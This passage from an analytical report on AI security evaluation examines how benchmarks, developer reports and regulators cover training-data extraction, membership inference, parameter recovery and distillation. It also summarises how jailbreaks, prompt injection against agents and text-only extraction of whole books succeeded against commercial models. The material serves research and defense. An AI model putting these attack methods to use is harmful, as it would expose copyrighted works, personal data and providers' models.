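Other projects also use "security" to mean resistance to jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A model could rank first and still reproduce its training data in response to an ordinary request.

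### Why the score does not describe the weights

Suppose two models each give 95 safe replies to 100 privacy prompts, but only 80 under attack. In the 15 additional failures, model A makes up plausible home addresses, and model B recites real ones from its training data. A judge that sees only the prompt and the reply will give both models the same score, because identifying model B's leak requires a list of the real addresses.

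The score can also change while the weights stay the same. If model B's provider adds a filter that blocks anything resembling an address, the model may give 100 safe replies both before and during an attack. The addresses are still in its weights, and anyone who gets around the filter can extract them. The provider could instead retrain the model without the addresses but leave it just as willing to answer. The model might then invent addresses where it used to recite them, and its score would not improve.

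A model that leaks a lot can even have a small gap. In the book experiments, the researchers recovered far more of *Harry Potter* from Gemini 2.5 Pro than from GPT-4.1. Gemini continued the book without a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 needed one. If a benchmark counted reciting the book as a violation, Gemini would already fail before the attack, so the attack could add little. GPT-4.1 would refuse before the attack and sometimes comply under it, so its gap would be larger.

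A related problem is that refusals can raise safety scores. Maple and colleagues point out that a system that does nothing is trivially safe, and recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores. Even this is not enough for extraction, because a capable model that refuses to recite books could get the same two scores whether it has memorized hundreds of them or none.

Membership inference, parameter recovery and distillation can all succeed without an unsafe reply. A judge might label every reply in a successful distillation campaign as safe, which would give the system a safety score of 100 percent.

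### Copyrighted text in HarmBench and HELM

HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, mainly tests whether jailbreaks can get a model to comply with harmful requests. Goel and colleagues count 18 jailbreak techniques in it. But 100 of its 400 text-only requests ask for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics or book passages. For these, the testers compare the reply with the real text instead of asking a judge model whether it seems harmful. They use a hashing method that breaks both texts into short overlapping pieces and estimates how many they share.

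This tests extraction directly, though only for a narrow range of text. A model fails if its output matches the real lyrics, but not if it writes original lyrics in the singer's style. The reference is a published work rather than the developer's training data, so a match has the same limits as evidence as it does in the experiments on commercial models.

The overall HarmBench score does not show this result separately. A model that recited every copyrighted text and refused everything else would have an attack success rate of 25 percent on the text-only requests, the same as a model that recited none of them and complied with a third of the other 300 requests. A reader interested in memorization needs the separate copyright score, which still depends on both what the model memorized and whether it refuses to output it.

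HELM, a broad set of tests that Stanford University researchers released in 2022, has a scenario closer to the standard extraction test. Testers give the model the opening of a passage from a book or from Linux source code and compare its continuation with the original. They measure the longest stretch of text the two share and the edit distance between them. The original study found that long verbatim reproduction was uncommon overall but noticeable for popular books, and that more accurate models reproduced more. Both findings agree with the later work on open-weight models.

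The ChatGPT experiments showed that chat models can fail completion tests on text they have memorized, so a low HELM score for a current chat product would be weak evidence that it had memorized little. HELM's separate 2024 safety leaderboard combines tests of harmful requests, bias and excessive refusal but does not include the copyright scenario, so it has no memorization results.

### Email addresses in DecodingTrust and TrustLLM

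Two other research suites test whether models reveal personal data. Both use the Enron emails, a large collection of company correspondence that US regulators made public and that many language models have trained on. In DecodingTrust (2023), testers give the model either the words that precede an address in a real email or the address owner's name, and check whether it supplies the correct address. TrustLLM (2024) has a similar test. Both directly measure the extraction of email addresses, because they check the model's answers against real records.

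A model can also answer correctly by guessing. Company addresses usually follow a pattern, such as firstname.lastname, so a model shown five names with their addresses can work out a sixth person's address without having memorized it. To measure how much this matters, testers could ask for the addresses of people at a similar company whose emails were never public. If the model gets those right as often as the Enron addresses, the test is measuring its ability to complete a pattern.

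A refusal does not show whether the model could have answered correctly, so TrustLLM reports three figures: the share of requests the model refuses, the share of all requests it answers with the correct address, and the share of answered requests for which the address is correct. If a model refuses 80 of 100 requests and gives ten correct addresses, it is correct on 10 percent of all requests and 50 percent of those it answers. A user of the service may care mostly about the 10 percent. The 50 percent is more informative about what a jailbreak could extract, though it may be too high an estimate if the model tends to answer easier requests.

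In another DecodingTrust privacy test, the testers put personal details into the conversation and then try to get the model to repeat them. Like the sister's phone number, these details come from the context, not the training data. An overall privacy score that combines both tests can fall because a model repeats its context too readily or because it has memorized more training data, and those problems have different remedies.

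### AIR-Bench, AgentDojo and Inspect

AIR-Bench 2024 consists of 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. The categories include many kinds of privacy violation. Each prompt is a request for help with something undesirable, and the score reflects whether the model refuses. The benchmark therefore covers training-data extraction indirectly at most, because a request for help with a privacy attack tests whether the model will assist, not whether the attack would work on the model itself.

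AgentDojo tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email and calendars. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes it as a test of prompt injection against agents that work with untrusted data. If a hidden instruction makes an agent forward a security code from the user's inbox, the leaked data does not come from the model's weights, so AgentDojo does not cover any of the four attacks on model internals.

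Inspect is a software framework for running evaluations, not a single test. The UK AI Security Institute developed it, and a companion collection contains many existing tests that anyone can run with it. The collection covers an attack only if one of its tests does. Its well-known safeguard tests concern harmful requests, harmful tasks for agents and prompt injection. Readers learn very little from a report that a developer "ran Inspect" unless it also names the evaluations.

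### Data handed to an agent

In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published a test of "data leakage" that shows how broad the term is. Baek and colleagues gave three agents 12 routine office and personal tasks, such as preparing handover documents for new employees, processing refunds and booking flights. They tested whether the agents would mishandle sensitive information while doing what the user had asked, with no attacker involved.

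The institutes looked for five kinds of failure: not recognizing sensitive data such as passwords, sending information to the wrong audience, breaking an explicit rule, using more data than the task required, and opening records outside the task. For each task they wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether every email avoided disclosing an access key for a software service. A judge model checked the agent's whole sequence of actions as well as its final answer. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely, and they often mishandled data in tasks they finished successfully.

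The agent received all of this information through its tools. The study is strong evidence that agents handle documents carelessly, but it is not evidence about extraction from the weights, and it does not claim to be.

An agent that gives up before sending an email cannot leak anything in it, so the institutes mark the criteria for that email as not applicable and report how often they do so. Otherwise, a failing agent would look safe. Extraction testers could treat refusals the same way, because a refusal shows that the safeguard worked but not what the model had memorized.

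### A review of 210 benchmarks

The suites described so far are prominent, but they are a small selection. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found three patterns relevant to coverage.

Most of the benchmarks (170, or 81 percent) test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already understand in outline, and only seven look beyond those risks. This focus on known risks does not explain the absence of membership inference or parameter recovery, because researchers have known about both for years and can specify the tests in advance.

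The review also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79 percent, rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of tests that a model passes. A pass rate treats all failures alike, but the harm from extraction depends heavily on what text the model reproduces. Ten reproductions of the MIT license would lower the pass rate more than one reproduction of a patient's record. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for those levels in just 14.

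One proposed partial remedy is to multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how often people make that request. On AIR-Bench, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of prompts about self-harm, and about 0.05 percent of the conversations in a public collection were on that topic. The adjusted rate is 0.022 × 0.0005, or about one unsafe reply in 90,000 conversations. This adjustment is reasonable for harms that arise in ordinary use, but it would be misleading for extraction, because ordinary users almost never attempt it, while a single attacker can send thousands of requests and publish the result.

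Seventy-two benchmarks, or 34 percent, state which risks they leave uncovered. For the other 138, a user has to work out the gaps from the test items. This is one reason it is hard to find benchmarks that explicitly exclude extraction and membership inference. When a benchmark doesn't mention an attack, its developers may have considered and rejected it, or they may never have thought of it.

Yu and colleagues cite the leakage of private data through training-data extraction as a documented harm of AI systems. For their main percentages, however, they group benchmarks by how well researchers understand the risk and how testers score it, not by type of attack. The 81 percent is therefore not the share of benchmarks that omit extraction, and a benchmark that checks for memorized email addresses would be grouped with all others that test known risks. The review supports the general complaint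 that coverage is uneven and poorly documented, but showing that suites omit particular attacks requires examining the suites themselves.

### Coverage by suite

The table applies the three degrees to each suite. "Not run" means that testers do not carry out the attack and score its success, even if the documents mention it.

| Suite | Training-data extraction | Membership inference, parameter recovery and distillation | Basis of the relevant score |
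|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Indirect | Not run | Content of a single reply |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark v1.0 | Indirect | Not run | Increase in unsafe replies under attack |
| HarmBench | Direct, for copyrighted works | Not run | Overlap with the real text |
| HELM, copyright scenario | Direct, for books and code | Not run | Longest match and edit distance |
| DecodingTrust | Direct, for email addresses | Not run | Match with the real address |
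| TrustLLM | Direct, for email addresses | Not run | Match with the real address, with refusals reported separately |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Indirect at most | Not run | Refusal of the request |
| AgentDojo | None | Not run | Success of an injected instruction |
| Inspect collection | Depends on the evaluation | Depends on the evaluation | Set by each evaluation |
| Singapore-Korea test | None | Not run | Handling of data reached through tools |

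Most of the suites with direct coverage are older. HELM's scenario dates from 2022, DecodingTrust from 2023, and HarmBench and TrustLLM from 2024. Researchers can still run all four, but their targets are public and fixed. A developer could train a model to refuse requests for the specific songs and addresses in these tests, which would improve its scores without removing other memorized text. In 2025, Stanford was still adding leaderboards to HELM and the Inspect collection was still accepting new evaluations, but active projects can contain outdated tests.

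MLCommons has the clearest record of continued work. It publishes AILuminate results in English and French and is developing Chinese and Hindi versions. Maple and colleagues are preparing version 1.1 of the jailbreak benchmark, with more attacks, a broader choice of models and better human labels for checking the judges. These changes would make the resilience gap more accurate, but it would still measure how often a model gives unsafe replies.

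## Specialized benchmarks, developers' own tests and official requirements

General suites leave out membership inference, but researchers have built separate benchmarks for it. These benchmarks grade the membership test rather than the model. Each contains texts that some model trained on (members) and texts that it did not (non-members), and a test does well if it can tell them apart. The main difficulty in building one is finding non-members that differ from the members only in being left out of training.

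### Dates in WikiMIA

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark. Its members are 394 Wikipedia event pages from before 2017, which models such as LLaMA and GPT-NeoX very probably trained on because their developers used copies of Wikipedia. Its non-members are 394 pages about events after January 1, 2023, which no earlier model could have seen. The labels are therefore reliable, and anyone can add newer events as new models appear. On this benchmark, Shi and colleagues' new score, Min-K%, outperformed older ones, with an average AUC of 0.72 against 0.67 for raw loss.

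But the two groups also come from different periods. Suppose the benchmark included the sentences "The Winter Olympics opened in Sochi on February 7, 2014" and "France hosted the Rugby World Cup final on October 28, 2023". A rule that classifies a text as a member if its latest date is before 2023 would label both correctly. The rule doesn't use the model, so its score would be the same whatever the model had been trained on.

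Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested this rule in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it identified 52.3 percent of WikiMIA's members, compared with 43.2 percent for the best published membership test, which, unlike the rule, uses a model's probabilities. Das and colleagues then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which considers only which words a text contains, on 80 percent of the benchmark. It identified 94.7 percent of the members in the rest.

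Such methods are called blind because they ignore the model. Das and colleagues found one that beat the best published result on each of eight datasets, including these six:

| Dataset | Measure | Best published test | Best blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
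| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The first arXiv dataset takes its non-members from the month right after the training data ended, to keep the gap in time small, but most of its members are much older. Das and colleagues identified 10.6 percent of the members, with no false positives, by labeling a paper a member if it cited only work from before 2022. The second arXiv dataset takes all its members from February 2023 and all its non-members from March. The March papers were still about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a file label from a conference with a deadline that month. However, the blind method beat the published tests only slightly on this dataset, and both barely worked.

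A blind method's success shows that a high score on the benchmark could come from detecting either dates or membership, so the benchmark cannot establish that a model leaks membership. Das and colleagues conclude that the existing evaluations provide no evidence about such leakage. That seems right for these datasets, but models can still leak membership. The OLMo 2 experiment, where coin flips decided which documents went into training, found a real but weak effect.

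Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in their critical survey, *SoK*. They counted at least ten new membership tests that developers had evaluated on datasets assembled after the model's release. Their bag-of-words classifier separated WikiMIA's members from its non-members almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99.

Meeus and colleagues also examined which words distinguished members from non-members. In WikiMIA these were mostly years, as expected, but other datasets had subtler differences. In the Project Gutenberg dataset, the two groups were matched on original publication date, from 1850 to 1910. The classifier still reached an AUC of 0.997 because the site had changed the standard text it adds to each book. When they cut the first and last tenth of every book to remove that text, the AUC was still 0.889, partly because of old spellings such as "mediæval". Groups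 matched on every feature someone can think of may therefore still differ in ways a classifier can detect.

### MIMIR and the overlap problem

A random split avoids this problem. The Pile, a public collection of text, has a randomly chosen test portion, which provides natural non-members for the Pythia models that trained on the rest. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) used this split to run five membership tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They released their code and data as a benchmark called MIMIR.

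Most tests did little better than guessing. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any model, except on code from GitHub. For the largest model, AUCs on the Pile as a whole ranged from 0.511 to 0.558, and the highest came from a comparison with a reference model.

Duan and colleagues give two explanations. The models had trained about once on a huge amount of text, which leaves a weak trace of each document. The non-members also shared much of their wording with the training data. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member also occurred in the training data, as did 76.9 percent of those in a GitHub non-member. It is debatable whether a text counts as unseen if the model has trained on three quarters of its phrases.

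Researchers could discard the non-members that overlap most, but this leaves unusual non-members and so brings back a difference between the groups. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20 percent overlap, the AUC of the loss test on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666, and the AUC of a test based on file compression reached 0.908 on GitHub. They warn other researchers against altering their benchmarks in this way.

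They nevertheless released filtered versions in MIMIR, and Meeus and colleagues tested two of them with the bag-of-words classifier. On the strictly filtered version, its AUC was between 0.54 and 0.86, depending on the type of text. On the milder version, which removes only non-members that share more than 80 percent of their 13-word sequences with the training data, the classifier stayed close to chance except on GitHub. Meeus and colleagues then ran older and newer membership tests on the milder version without GitHub. None did significantly better than random guessing, including five recent methods whose developers had reported improvements.

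Duan and colleagues also measured how much a time gap between members and non-members raises the score. They kept the same model and still drew members from Wikipedia, but replaced the non-members with articles from August 2023 or later. The best AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796. An AUC near 0.8 on a date-based benchmark can therefore occur with very little membership leakage.

Researchers still use these datasets. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) introduces a test for models that return only text, and reports results on WikiMIA, the new WikiMIA-25, and the seven-word version of MIMIR. The date rule also works without probabilities, so a good WikiMIA score remains hard to interpret.

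Rezaei and Liu found that tests often mistake close neighbors of training examples for members, but a result from Duan and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They replaced 5 percent of the tokens in member texts with similar ones. On arXiv papers, at a threshold that flagged 10 percent of true non-members, the loss test flagged only 2.5 percent of the altered members. The two results may concern different kinds of near-duplicate. Automatic substitutions can make a text less natural, which raises its loss, whereas a newspaper's light edit of an agency story would not.

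### Splitting the data at a checkpoint

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, to separate members from non-members. Text used in training before the checkpoint forms the member group, and text used after it forms the non-member group. Because developers shuffle the training data before they start, neither group should be systematically newer, longer or more technical than the other.

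For the Pythia models, they used the checkpoint at step 97,000 of 143,000, just before the end of the first pass through the data. They first checked the split with four blind methods, whose AUCs were between 0.490 and 0.505. They then ran six published membership tests on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. None had an AUC significantly above 0.5. One test caught 2.5 percent of the members of the smallest model's training data at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, but this advantage shrank on larger models.

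The AUCs have standard errors of about 0.013, so a test would need an AUC of about 0.525 to be distinguishable from chance. Banaei and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.519 for raw loss on OLMo 2, which is below that threshold. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the results for Pythia rule out strong leakage through these tests but not weak leakage. Wang and colleagues also lacked the resources to run LiRA, which needs many reference models.

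The method requires the training data, the checkpoints and the exact order of the text, so nobody outside the developer can use it on a commercial model. Pythia and OLMo provide all three, but Llama and Qwen do not. The result applies to the checkpoint and not to the finished model, which later trained on the supposed non-members.

Meeus and colleagues discuss two other fixes: developers can insert unique random strings into the training data, like the canaries described earlier, or researchers can fine-tune a model on a random half of a small dataset. Fine-tuning takes little compute, but models usually see the fine-tuning data several times, so the tests work much better on it than on the original training data. For models that are already public, Meeus and colleagues suggest the comparison around the training cutoff described earlier.

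### A toolkit with four attacks

In *LLM-PBE*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) present a toolkit that tests a model for privacy problems, including training-data extraction, membership inference, prompt leaking and jailbreaks, but not parameter recovery or distillation. They used it on Pythia, Llama 2, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but did not run every attack on every model. Each attack has its own measure, such as the share of email addresses the model completes correctly, or the share of training-set members a test identifies at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

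The toolkit tests extraction with the Enron emails, as DecodingTrust and TrustLLM do. To check whether a model could guess an address without having memorized it, Li and colleagues also asked Pythia models for addresses from a set of invented emails in the same format as the real ones. The models' success rate on the invented addresses was zero in most cases, while their accuracy on the real ones increased with model size. This is good evidence that the Enron results for these models reflect memorization.

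The results also show why a single security score can mislead. Among the Llama 2 chat models, larger ones resisted jailbreaks better but revealed more training data:

| Llama 2 model | Email addresses extracted | Success of handwritten jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 3.54% | 58.2% |
| 13 billion weights | 3.72% | 56.7% |
| 70 billion weights | 4.59% | 47.4% |

A buyer who chose the model with the best jailbreak result would also have chosen the one that leaked the most addresses, though extraction rates differed by only about one percentage point.

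Li and colleagues considered membership tests on the original training data infeasible because they did not know exactly what it contained. They instead fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on European Court of Human Rights cases for four passes through the data. The simplest test then had an AUC of 0.979, compared with values near 0.5 for Pythia's original training data. The toolkit's membership results therefore apply to fine-tuning, such as a hospital might do with its own records, and do not show what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

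The same experiment compared two protections. Removing names and other personal details from the cases before fine-tuning reduced extraction from 24.2 to 4.0 percent, but raised the model's perplexity on new cases from 7.53 to 14.01. With differential privacy at *ε* = 8, extraction fell to 3.2 percent, the AUC fell to 0.509, and perplexity rose only to 8.02. Fine-tuning with differential privacy also takes far less computation than applying it to all of a large model's training.

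### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain text, for example because someone has asked the developer to delete their data. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses extraction and membership inference to test how well eight such methods remove news articles and the *Harry Potter* books from a model. Its scores therefore describe the unlearning methods, not the commercial models on which a developer might use them.

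The extraction measure, VerbMem, resembles the standard test but uses a ROUGE score instead of requiring an exact match. The score is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. A separate measure uses questions about the content, since a model that can no longer reproduce a book's wording might still be able to describe its plot.

The membership measure, PrivLeak, compares the unlearned model with one that the researchers retrained without the text:

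*PrivLeak = (A_unlearned − A_retrained) / A_retrained*

*A* is the AUC of a Min-K% test that compares the forgotten text with similar text that was never in the model's training data. Under MUSE's sign convention, *A* is close to 0 if the forgotten text still scores as more likely to be training data than the unseen text, and close to 1 if it scores as less likely. For the retrained model, *A* should be about 0.5. If the unlearned model's *A* is 0.05, PrivLeak is −90 percent, and the method has removed too little. If its *A* is 0.95, PrivLeak is +90 percent.

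The second result is also a leak, because anyone who sees that a model assigns abnormally low probabilities to one novel can infer that somebody tried to remove it and that it was once in the training data. Most of the eight methods reduced verbatim copying to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage by this measure. A developer who checked only for copied text would have missed the leakage in the other seven.

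MUSE partly avoids the flaw in WikiMIA. Lee and colleagues assigned the news articles to groups at random, and comparison with a retrained model helps cancel out differences between the groups. But *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that Min-K% results can vary a lot between random samples. Min-K% is also a weak test, so a large PrivLeak is stronger evidence of a leak than a small one is that nothing leaked. *GROM* (2026) reports a PrivLeak of −3.80 percent on the news articles for a new unlearning method, compared with more than 100 percent for two older methods. This is a clear improvement on the benchmark, but a stronger membership test might still detect the deleted articles.

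To calculate PrivLeak for a commercial model, a developer would need to retrain the model without the deleted text, and developers use unlearning methods to avoid such retraining. The benchmark can therefore help a developer choose a method, but it does not show whether a particular deletion from a commercial model succeeded.

### What developers publish

Developers have the training data, so they can run the standard extraction test directly. Meta reported results from this test in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. For the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, the average rate of exact matches was 1.13 percent at a test length of 50 tokens and 3.91 percent at 1,000 tokens. Meta described these rates as low and roughly equal to those of Llama 2 models of the same size.

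The tests on whole books showed that such averages can hide heavy memorization of particular works. The same report covers a smaller model, Llama 3.1 70B, from which Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book.

Google's reports on Gemini have used the standard 50-token test, with separate counts for exact and approximate matches. According to the 2025 report, the Gemini 2.5 generation memorized much less than Google's earlier models. But that result is an average, and it does not rule out extensive memorization of individual books. Ahmed and colleagues were able to extract most of a famous novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

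Developers could make such figures more informative by reporting the works or records from which the model reproduces the most text, along with results for longer prompts and repeated sampling. They could also test both the finished service and the underlying model, to separate what the weights contain from what the safeguards block.

The published rates for Llama 3 and Gemini 2.5 do not carry over to the models that Meta and Google released in 2026, or to models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anyone assessing a current model needs that model's own rate, which its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) may include. A rate is usable only if the developer also states the prompt and continuation lengths, the data sampled, the number of attempts, and whether the test used the chat service or the underlying model. OpenAI's test of how often attackers recover hidden reasoning shows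 that a company can publish attack results for a named commercial model, but it does not measure extraction of memorized text.

### Catalogues of attacks

Official documents and industry guides can name these attacks as risks, require developers to produce evidence about them, or supply a test with a scoring rule. Most of the well-known documents only name them as risks.

NIST's AI 100-2 is a voluntary taxonomy that gives engineers and regulators a common vocabulary. It covers training-data extraction, membership inference and model extraction, and reviews defenses against them. It does not set an acceptable extraction rate or any other standard that a company could pass or fail.

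The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit group, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition puts leaked training data under "sensitive information disclosure". The first edition had a separate entry for model theft, but OWASP later moved the copying of a model through its API into "unbounded consumption", which is mainly about excessive use. This makes some sense because distillation needs many queries, but a reader scanning the headings could easily miss that the list covers model copying.

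MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a database of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS groups membership inference, training-data reconstruction and model extraction as ways to get information out through an inference API. Security teams can use these entries to plan tests, but they have to decide how to run and score them.

Japan's AI Safety Institute updated its catalogue, *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems*, in April 2026. The catalogue sorts attacks into 12 types by the part of the system they exploit. Model extraction is one type. Another, "training and reference info gathering", includes both membership inference and data extraction. The catalogue excludes the theft of model files through network weaknesses.

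For each attack, AISI Japan lists what the attacker must be able to do and which kinds of model researchers have attacked. It includes language models under membership inference and data extraction. Its entry on model extraction cites work on image classifiers, models for tabular data and an older type of text model, although the institute notes that other systems may also be vulnerable. The entry omits the recovery of OpenAI's final matrices, so a reader could underestimate how relevant model extraction is to chat services. The catalogue also lists training-data leakage through access to fine-tuning, which *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* explored.

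### European commitments on copyright and security

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the copyright chapter, signatories commit to technical safeguards that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in infringing ways. The safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, includes commitments to protect their weights from theft.

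This requires a signatory to act on the risk as well as name it. But the copyright commitment concerns the model's outputs, so an effective filter could satisfy it even if the weights still held entire novels. The code also does not specify how many prompts a signatory must try, how long a copied passage must be to count, or what failure rate is acceptable, so two companies could report that their safeguards work after running very different tests.

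### When a model counts as anonymous

European data-protection law gives developers a stronger reason to measure extraction. It applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so developers benefit if a trained model counts as anonymous. The Hamburg data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, since it contains only weights and fragments of words. Under that view, the law would still cover training and the model's outputs, but not possession of the model.

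The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a less permissive position in December 2024. In Opinion 28/2024, it concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must assess each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

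The Board then listed evidence that an authority can examine, including how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether training used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resists known attacks such as membership inference, regurgitation of training data, and reconstruction. A developer who claims its model is anonymous should therefore be able to document tests against such attacks. The Board did not choose a benchmark or set a numerical threshold for "insignificant".

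A low average extraction rate would only weakly support such a claim, because the standard protects each individual. If a model trained on records of a million people and a test extracted the details of 0.01 percent of them, the model would have revealed the details of 100 people. The developer would need to look for the people at greatest risk, such as those whose details occur on many pages, and to justify the number of attempts.

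How much a membership inference result shows depends on the strength of the test. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Min-K% did little better than chance, while a comparison with a closely matched reference model did much better. A developer could truthfully report only the weak test, but an authority would have good reason to ask for the stronger one, because the developer has the checkpoints and training data needed to build a close reference model.

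## The reasons for leaving these attacks out, and the replies

Benchmark developers seldom explain why they leave an attack out. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 72 state which risks they do not cover, and even those may not include a reason. The scope statement of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, for example, does not mention training-data extraction or membership inference. Most explanations for the gaps are therefore other people's inferences.

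Two papers supply much of the material for these inferences, though neither sets out to explain what benchmarks omit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that security problems in language models are less clearly defined than those in earlier, simpler models, as well as harder to solve and to measure. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe how research on AI safety and research on AI security grew apart. These papers and the published attacks suggest six arguments for leaving the attacks out:

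| Argument | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Unknown training data | Stated by Li and colleagues for membership tests; inferred for other attacks |
| Access and cost | Stated by Wang and colleagues for LiRA, and by Ahmed and colleagues for the number of books they tried |
| Scores that cannot be repeated | Inferred from a complaint by Rando and colleagues about commercial models |
| Little harm | Inferred from the results of published attacks |
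| Outside the scope of safety | Stated by one research funder for its own grants; inferred for benchmarks |
| Developers' incentives | Conjecture about motives |

### Unknown training data

Testers can score an attack only if they know what the model trained on, and providers keep this secret. This would mean that nobody outside the provider can score an attack on a commercial model. Li and colleagues gave this reason for not running membership tests on the original training data of the models in their toolkit.

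The first premise is false for extraction, because a long verbatim match with a published work is strong evidence that the model trained on those words. In November 2025, the Regional Court Munich I accepted a similar comparison as proof when it held OpenAI liable for copying song lyrics in GEMA v. OpenAI. According to the judgment's headnotes, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish that a model has memorized a work by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. The judges had an easier task than a benchmark developer would, because both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*.

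The court also says in its statement of facts that researchers can recognize memorized output without the training data by combining measures such as perplexity and entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens). This is too optimistic as a general rule. A simple number sequence would look memorized by both measures, so testers still need comparable passages from outside the training data.

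The argument is much stronger for membership inference, because outsiders can rarely be sure which texts were not in the training data. Rando and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledges its training data may include material from after the official cutoff. Even with a published list of the training data, people would still dispute whether near-copies of listed texts count as members.

If a provider did publish such a list, though, anyone could check it for a document instead of running a membership test. The test would still measure how much the model reveals about its data, which is what a benchmark should report. A developer can measure this by deciding at random which documents to train on, as Banaei and colleagues did with OLMo 2. So the argument applies to membership scores produced by outsiders working alone, but not to those a developer produces with an evaluator.

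Testing parameter recovery and distillation does not require the training data. For parameter recovery, testers compare the result with the model's actual width or final matrix, and OpenAI confirmed five widths for Carlini and colleagues. For distillation, testers run an ordinary benchmark on the copy before and after training.

### Access and cost

The strongest attacks need full log-probabilities, dozens of reference models or millions of queries. People who run benchmarks on commercial models usually have a limited budget and see only the model's text output. These limits justify leaving such attacks out altogether only if weaker versions would provide no useful information.

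This further premise is false for extraction. Ahmed and colleagues recovered long stretches of books through text-only access. Their listed costs for the second phase of their procedure, covering four books on all four services, total about $591, including $435 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and less than $4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They say that cost limited how many books they tested, which is believable for Claude. At the same average cost per book, the 200 books that Cooper and colleagues ran on open-weight models would cost about $22,000 on Claude and $185 on Gemini. A benchmark could cost far less if extraction stopped after the first few pages of each book. GEMA's lawyers obtained their evidence by asking ChatGPT for the lyrics in ordinary conversations.

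Since a stronger attack might recover more, a suite that uses a cheap extraction test should report its result as a minimum.

A positive result from a weak membership test is often wrong, so these tests cannot establish even a minimum level of leakage. The better tests need reference models, which outsiders cannot afford to train at commercial scale. Developers may already have saved versions of their models that can serve as references, so the cost argument is considerably weaker for them.

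For parameter recovery, access matters more than cost, because OpenAI no longer offers the combination of logit bias and log-probabilities that made the attack cheap. Testers can still use a few queries to check whether an interface offers this combination, by comparing the log-probabilities returned with and without a bias. A benchmark could include this check without recovering any weights.

A small distillation test like Jiang's is affordable too, but it cannot show what a competitor would gain from millions of exchanges. Testing a commercial model this way may also require the provider's permission, which Carlini and colleagues obtained before they recovered any weights. For distillation and weight recovery, a benchmark developer may need the provider's consent more than a larger budget.

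### Scores that cannot be repeated

Rando and colleagues observe that developers often patch a commercial model as soon as someone reports an attack, often without announcing the change. Other researchers then can't confirm the result or compare it with a later one. On this argument, a benchmark that needs repeatable scores should leave out attacks that providers keep patching.

Good evidence shows that commercial products change in this way. OpenAI worked to mitigate the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, and Ahmed and colleagues confined their book experiments to about a month because production systems are unstable. Even within that period, GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one.

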